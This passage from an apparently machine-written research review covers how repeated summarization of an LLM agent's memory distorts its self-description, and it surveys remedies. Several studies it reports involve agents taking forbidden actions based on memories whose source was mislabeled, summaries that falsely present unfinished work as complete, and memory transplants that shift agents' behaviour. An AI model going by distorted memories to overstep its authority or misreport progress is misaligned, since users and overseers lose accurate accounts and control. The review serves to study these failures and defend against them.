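(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

The same calculation gives 94% for the loss of thoroughness. The last column of the table shows that the agent's answers also no longer matched the description it was using.

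The experiment is very small. Each figure averages five answers from a single model, so changing one rating of the restored agent by one point would move the 0.68 by 0.04. The agent also reached 7, the top of the scale, with the edited description alone, so the ratings could not show any further effect of the memories.

A more serious problem is that the memories were requests from the user, such as to lead with what to do rather than with caveats, including an explicit request to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. A careful assistant could reasonably follow such requests under either description. Tallam did not test an agent that received the same requests but never had the edited description, and it might also have scored 5.4. The result shows that stored requests can outweigh a self-description, but it may not show that an old identity persists.

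Tallam later ran a pilot with two other small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ten new questions. This time the memory was a fixed set of 50 generic technical questions and answers. Tallam measured the distance in meaning between each answer and the original agent's answer. After the original description was restored, 78% to 80% of that distance remained.

But the edited description can't have caused this distance, because the 50 items were written in advance and would have been the same without it. The agent may have imitated the short answers in its memory. Haiku's answers averaged 1,726 characters with the original description and no memory, 1,530 with the edited description alone, and 1,143 with the original description and the memory. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the lasting effects of a memory from the effects of adding any text at all, and plans further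 tests with the memory cleared or replaced by neutral filler.

### Agents with another agent's memory

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that memory can change an agent's behavior while its description stays fixed. In the simulation, 50 agents with no assigned task chat on three social platforms and write their own memories. Each agent has a persona in its system prompt that never changes. In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

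They then swapped memories and personas in saved copies of the agents, to avoid disturbing the simulation. Twenty ordinary agents received the authoritarian agent's memory but kept their own personas. Their scores on a set of personality tests moved about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian agent's. Giving an agent the authoritarian persona while keeping its ordinary memory had a slightly smaller effect.

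Alisch and colleagues also swapped the memories and conversation histories of the authoritarian agent and an ordinary one, then restarted the simulation. By that point, the authoritarian agent had stopped doing anything. The ordinary agent that received its history also did nothing for the next 24 hours. In all 45 of its turns, the wording of its written reasoning was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own in an unaltered run.

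Inactivity is easy to imitate, and the exchanged history contained many recent examples of it. All of the personality results involve the same authoritarian donor and the same model, Qwen3.5-122B. Replacing an agent's whole memory with another agent's is also a much bigger change than distorting a few sentences in a summary. The experiment therefore shows how much memory can change an agent, but it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary compaction.

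### Holding the name steady while behavior changes

These results may be compatible with the Paul experiments, where a persona in the system prompt prevented every failure. Fraile Navarro measured which identity the agent spoke as, while Tallam and Alisch and colleagues measured how agents answered questions or behaved. A fixed description could keep an agent speaking as the same identity even if its behavior changes.

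The billing agent's system prompt, for instance, might call it the company's careful billing assistant. The agent could keep describing itself that way for months while the many records of hurried jobs in its memory led it to skip more and more tests. Asking the agent who it is would not reveal this change.

The best place for a description may also depend on what it is meant to control. The system prompt determined Paul's name. But *ContextEcho* found that an identity reminder influenced an agent's manner slightly more when it was in the conversation than when the same content was in the system prompt, with four Claude models scoring 0.15 to 0.43 points higher. Recent text may influence an agent's style more than its name, but no study has compared the two directly.

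None of these studies isolates the effect of repeated summarization. Fraile Navarro left the conversation history intact, Tallam added memories to an agent that had none, and Alisch and colleagues moved memories between agents. *ContextEcho* studied real compactions, but it measured the agent's manner.

Woolford and Suzuki come closest to showing that a compactor's account of an agent's own work changes what the agent does next. They repeated their coding test with GPT-6.1 Terra, a commercial model. Every default summary presented the unfinished investigation as complete, and none of the 20 agents continued the original plan. When a different compactor kept the agent's own sentences, 14 of 20 agents continued it. With the smaller Qwen model, however, agents were not clearly more likely to abandon the plan when the summary ruled it out more firmly. The false verdict may therefore matter less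 than the loss of the agent's own words. The test also covers only one compaction, and the summaries described a plan rather than the agent's character.

### An experiment on repeated summarization

Researchers could extend Woolford and Suzuki's method of restarting one saved session with different compactors to the billing agent's notes about its own habits. They would produce two memories of equal length, one summarized directly from the complete log of the agent's jobs and one that had gone through ten rounds of summarization. Because the lengths match, shortening alone could not explain a difference between the two.

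They would also swap the self-description between the two memories to test whether it causes any change in the agent's behavior. The results in the last column below are invented.

| Self-description | Rest of the memory | Jobs in which the agent skips the slow tests |
|---|---|---|
| Summarized once | Summarized once | 10% |
| Summarized once | Summarized ten times | 12% |
| Summarized ten times | Summarized once | 25% |
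| Summarized ten times | Summarized ten times | 27% |

In this example, repeatedly summarizing the self-description raises the rate by 15 percentage points with either version of the other memories. Repeatedly summarizing the other memories adds only two points. If the figures in the two middle rows were swapped, the self-description would have little effect, and most of the increase would come from changes to the other memories.

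Every version would have to contain the same user instructions. Otherwise, an agent that had only lost an instruction to run the slow tests could appear to have changed character. A comparison with agents given the complete log would show how much a single summary changes the agent, and a comparison with agents given neutral text of the same length would show the effect of altering the context at all. Running each version with and without a fixed description in the system prompt would test whether the protection that worked for Paul's name also works for conduct.

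The researchers would ask each agent who it is and how it usually works, compare its answers with the log, and then give it tasks that a hasty agent would handle differently from a careful one. They would need about 100 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25%. Each agent would need its own chain of summaries, because agents that share a summary also share its errors.

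A longer version could let the agents keep working and summarizing for several weeks. An agent that reads "I tend to rush" and then rushes will log real hurried jobs, which will make the note accurate. Comparing the note with the log would then no longer reveal an error. Researchers could find out that the note had caused the behavior only by comparing the agent with copies that started from the same log but had a different note.

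## Can an agent compress its memory without distorting it?

An agent with a limited context window has to leave something out, but much of the distortion comes from how it does this. Usually one model rewrites everything at once, starting from its own previous summary, and nothing checks the result before the agent relies on it. Developers can change each of these steps, and each change prevents a different kind of distortion.

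| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize from the raw record | Losses that compound over many passes | The loss in a single summary |
| Hold some text out of the summary | Loss or rewording of the chosen text | Loss of anything nobody chose |
| Delete old text without rewriting it | Altered or invented statements | Omission |
| Check the summary before using it | Errors that the check can detect | Errors that matter only later |
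| Update one part of the memory at a time | Damage to the other parts | Damage to the updated part |
| Keep the self-description in its own file | Rewording of the self-description | Changes in what the agent does |

Most of the tests measured whether agents finished tasks or kept facts and instructions, so what they imply for self-descriptions is partly inference.

### Going back to the raw record

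If a compactor keeps each detail with probability 0.9 and always works from its previous summary, a detail from the start of the job has a 35% chance of surviving ten passes. If the compactor writes every summary from the raw record instead, the chance is 90% at every pass. The losses no longer compound, but each summary still lacks a tenth of the details. The 90% assumes that the summary grows with the record. If the record becomes ten times as long and the summary doesn't, far more will be missing after a single pass.

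Rereading the whole record at every pass takes a lot of time and computation. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes a method called ACM that needs less of both, because each pass summarizes only the messages since the last one and leaves earlier summaries unchanged. This avoids in-place rewriting, which did worst in the puzzle experiments. If each pass keeps 90% of the details it summarizes, an agent using ACM would keep 90% of the details from ten equal batches, compared with 59% if it rewrote its whole summary each time. But ten summaries take up about ten times as much room as one, so a long enough job will fill the context window again.

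ACM also stores the original messages under an identifier attached to each summary, so the agent can look up what the summary left out. If a summary contains a detail with probability p, and the agent finds a missing detail with probability r, the agent can use the detail with probability

p + (1 − p)r

With p at 0.9 and r at 0.8, this is 98%. After ten compounding passes, p falls to 0.35, but the result is still 87%. A good search can therefore make up for a poor summary.

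Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested such a search in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. Their system, GrepMem, saves every message and tool output to a plain-text log, and after the first compaction it gives the agent a tool to search the log for text patterns. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to use this and four other methods, each with a context window of about 33,000 tokens. In one test, the model read up to 968,000 tokens of records before receiving 24 questions about them. It answered 95–97% correctly with GrepMem, and at most 21% with summaries alone or with old tool outputs removed. When the model knew its three research questions from the start, GrepMem's advantage over summaries was only 8.8 points.

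The questions about records suit this kind of search because they ask for exact values and log entries, and the training included similar exercises. A search for "rush" would not find Ana's remark that the agent "moved too fast". The agent also has to suspect that something is missing before it will search. In Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, saving the full context to a file did not improve results. A harness can at least prompt the agent to look. According to Woolford and Suzuki, Claude Code gives the agent the location of the full transcript after compaction, with a warning that the summary may be out of date. Another coding agent, Pi, gives only a notice that the history was compacted.

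A search may also return a repeated mistake instead of the evidence against it. In the conversations used by *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), the items in a calculation appear once, and later messages keep repeating a wrong total. Searching the raw text did not reliably find the items. When a note kept the items instead of the total, Claude Opus recovered the right answer every time, but no model recovered it when the memory had dropped the items. Similarly, "I tend to rush" records a conclusion without the evidence behind it. A note that lists the March migration, Ana's opinion of it and nine unhurried jobs would let the agent reach a fairer one.

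Raw records grow without limit, but text takes up little storage. The 130,000 tokens a day in Zou's experiment would come to roughly 200 megabytes a year. *What to Keep, What to Forget* identifies retrieval as the bottleneck, because the agent can read only a small part of the archive at once and a longer archive produces more irrelevant matches. The archive also has to contain the original messages, not just summaries.

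### Holding instructions out of the summary

Wang and colleagues achieved their high retention of side constraints with a separate extractor. A small model reads each user message as it arrives, together with the agent's previous message in case the user says something like "do that going forward". If the user has stated a lasting constraint, the model adds a one-sentence version to a list. The harness attaches this list to the summary after every compaction, so the compactor never rewrites it.

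The list contained 90.3% of the constraints in chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in web research. With the list attached, the model chose the compliant response 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%. Telling the compactor to preserve every lasting constraint helped much less, raising retention in chats from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. The extractor probably does better because it processes one message at a time and doesn't have to fit the result into a summary. Extraction took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens, and a fraction of a second when there was only one user message.

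These tests were easier than real use in one respect, because every constraint began with "For the rest of this session", the kind of cue the extractor looks for. Its prompt excludes instructions that apply only to the current task and discards uncertain cases, so it might well have dropped "don't act until I tell you to" from the inbox cleanup. The extractor did worst on limits to what the agent may do, missing about one in six of them in chats. It reads only what users say, so it would not record why the agent rejected a calculation library on Tuesday.

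A harness can also label each memory with what its source can authorize. In the full test by Zhan and colleagues, these labels prevented every forbidden action. A model identified the message that supported each memory, and a fixed rule then chose the label based on who sent the message. The labels were correct for 98.7% of 4,453 memories, and they barely changed the number of permitted actions, which was 140 of 350 with labels and 139 without them. That number stayed low partly because labels cannot restore claims that the model never stored.

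Labels work only if the agent follows them. In a test with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33% of cases when the memory's text didn't name its source. A general warning that memories might be unreliable was a poor substitute for labels. Averaged over seven models, it cut forbidden actions from 50% to 26%, but permitted actions fell by almost as much, so the warning mostly made the models less likely to act at all.

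*SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels individual claims, rather than whole entries, with their kind, authority and scope, and keeps the original wording available. For example, labeling "I rushed" with the scope "March migration only" could help prevent it from turning into "I tend to rush".

### Shortening without rewriting

Tool outputs make up about 84% of a typical turn in a coding agent's history, so a harness can save a lot of space by deleting old ones. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, replaced every output more than ten turns old with a placeholder, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", and kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, they compared this method with keeping the full history and with using summaries. Each cell shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

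| Model | Full history | Placeholders | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

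Placeholders did about as well as summaries with four of the five models. With the fifth, they did five points better than summaries, but both did worse than the full history. Placeholders were also cheaper in four of the five cases. Summaries sometimes made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with placeholders, perhaps because the summaries hid signs of failure that would have led it to stop.

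These models are old. Coding also suits the method, because its tool outputs are long and the agent can usually reopen a file. A search agent may need a fact from an old page, and *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) finds that the benefit there has limits. The number of turns to keep also needs tuning. In OpenHands, another harness, keeping ten turns sharply lowered performance, but keeping 58 worked. The agent's reasoning and actions still accumulate, so a very long job will eventually need another method. On a sample of 50 problems, using placeholders first and summaries only as a last resort cost 7% less than using placeholders alone.

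Replacing tool outputs with placeholders leaves an agent's descriptions of itself intact. A statement like "I probably rushed" survives word for word, including the hedge, but the outputs that could show whether it was true are removed.

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a more careful way to choose what to delete. The agent marks each stretch of work as exploration or action and names the exploration that each action relied on. When the context exceeds a limit, usually 80,000 tokens, a fixed rule deletes material from the oldest actions first, because their results are already in the files. It deletes exploration only after the actions that depended on it are gone, and it never deletes a user's message. No model rewrites the history during deletion, although when the agent finishes exploring, it does write a short description of what it learned.

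GPT-5.4 worked through 89 tasks in a single session this way, processing over 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. But the tasks were independent, so the agent didn't have to remember anything from one to the next. The result shows that leftover context from earlier tasks did little harm, but it is little evidence of whether the system keeps what a later task needs.

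In a small case study, an agent had to add a feature to the Linux kernel and then build on it. With ordinary compaction, it had to rediscover details of its earlier work, while with structured deletion it still had them. However, there was only one run with each method, and the agent with structured deletion later got stuck and needed human help.

The system depends on the agent marking its work correctly. Frequent deletions can also raise costs, because a provider can reuse its stored computation only for the part of the prompt before the first change. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent explored the same code again. Deleting actions first is a poor choice for preserving an agent's account of its own conduct, since the finished files may not show whether the agent hurried.

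### Checking a summary before the agent uses it

A harness can wait to see what the agent needs next before it replaces the full history. In *Slipstream*, Chen and colleagues let the agent continue from its full history while the compactor writes a summary in the background. The agent takes two to four more steps in that time, on average. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts that the agent used in those steps and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent starts using it.

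This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 8.8 points on coding and 1.3 to 4.6 points on web research, and cut running time by 11–40%. When Chen and colleagues removed the judge in one coding test, the agent was still faster but no more accurate, so the accuracy gain came from the judge. Much smaller judges preserved most of that gain. But the coding agents compacted every 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and an agent that compacts less often has fewer bad summaries to catch.

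Most of the errors that Chen and colleagues traced showed up quickly. In coding, 88% appeared within three steps. But a check that covers only the next few steps will miss an error that matters days later. The billing agent is unlikely to use "I probably rushed the March migration" in its next few steps, so the judge would probably miss it if the summary dropped "probably".

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, check summaries against the agent's history instead. They found that summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt mix observations with the compactor's own plans. By their estimate, up to 68% of the unfinished tasks in the summaries had no source in a tool output or the previous summary, compared with 3% of exact details such as names and numbers. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry. For example, a user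 wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary listed sending "the comma-separated movie list" as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found.

Min and Chen's filter deletes entries that lack a source and leaves the rest unchanged. It raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The filter has to run at every pass because the compactor keeps producing new unsupported plans. Each summary contained about four, but only about a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary, so they did not accumulate.

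Other errors can still build up, because the filter accepts the previous summary as a source. Once "I rushed the migration" has passed the check, later summaries can cite it as evidence. The filter also cannot restore anything the compactor omitted. In these benchmarks, the user gave instructions only at the start, and those instructions stayed in the context. A harness for longer conversations would also have to treat later user messages as sources, or the filter might delete the instructions in them.

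### Confining each update to one part of the memory

When an agent keeps all its notes in one text, a bad rewrite can affect everything it does. In *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, Inhar (2026) proposes dividing the memory into modules and updating them separately. Inhar defines interference as the expected difference between the agent's behavior before and after an update, and argues that it depends on how often the agent retrieves the updated modules. In a simple case, if updating a module changes behavior by d whenever the agent reads that module, and the agent reads it for a share q of requests, the expected interference is q × d. If the agent reads ten modules equally often, one at a time, q is 0.1 for each, compared with 1 for a single text.

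The argument assumes that an update doesn't change which modules the agent retrieves. Inhar's paper is a position paper, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues provide some supporting evidence. They gave an agent 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, and compared notes from the current task alone with notes consolidated from all tasks so far. The agent with consolidated notes finished 203 points behind the one with separate notes. It also accumulated overgeneralized notes about five times as fast and useless ones about 20 times as fast. But with separate notes, a lesson from one task can't help with another.

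Dividing the memory into modules limits how far damage spreads, but a module that a model rewrites ten times can still drift as far as it would in an undivided memory. A self-description benefits least if the harness loads it on every turn, because q is then 1.

### Keeping the self-description in its own file

Consolidation can't reword a file it has no permission to change. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) design a robot memory on this principle in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*. A fixed file defines the robot's certified identity, a log records events, and consolidation writes only to a separate table of lessons drawn from the log.

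To prove that the identity file was unchanged, they computed its hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash. The hash changed when they deliberately altered part of the file. It stayed the same after consolidation, as it had to, because the calculation doesn't use anything in the table.

An unchanged hash shows that the file is the same, but the robot may still behave differently. In Qin and colleagues' simulated test, the robot's planner read the table before acting, which reduced unproductive attempts to grasp objects by about 80% compared with having no memory. This change was an improvement, but the hash would also have stayed the same if the lessons in the table had been bad. Similarly, the persona that kept an agent answering as Paul and the reminder that restored an assistant's manner don't guarantee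 careful work.

The table may be more useful for self-descriptions than the protected file. Qin and colleagues fill it by counting events with a fixed rule, without a language model, and each entry includes the number of observations, a confidence score and a link to the log. The billing agent's entry could read "hurried in 1 of 10 migrations", which anyone could check by recounting. But someone first has to define hurrying so that a program can count it, and the rule skips events recorded only in free text, such as Ana's remark.

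Text that never changes can also become wrong. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) argues that a reliable correction should change a memory, while a rumor or an assistant's mistaken statement should not. A locked file blocks all of these changes, including the correction. Wang and colleagues' list of constraints has a similar problem, because the extractor adds new constraints but has no step for deleting those the user has withdrawn.

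Even a count can mislead if old events never lose weight, as in Qin and colleagues' table. Suppose the billing agent skipped the slow tests in 15 of 20 jobs before its developer replaced the model in June, and in none of the 20 jobs since. The table would give a rate of 38%, although the new model has never skipped them. If the log includes dates, the developer can recalculate the rate from June onward, which would be impossible with a note that said only "I tend to skip the slow tests."
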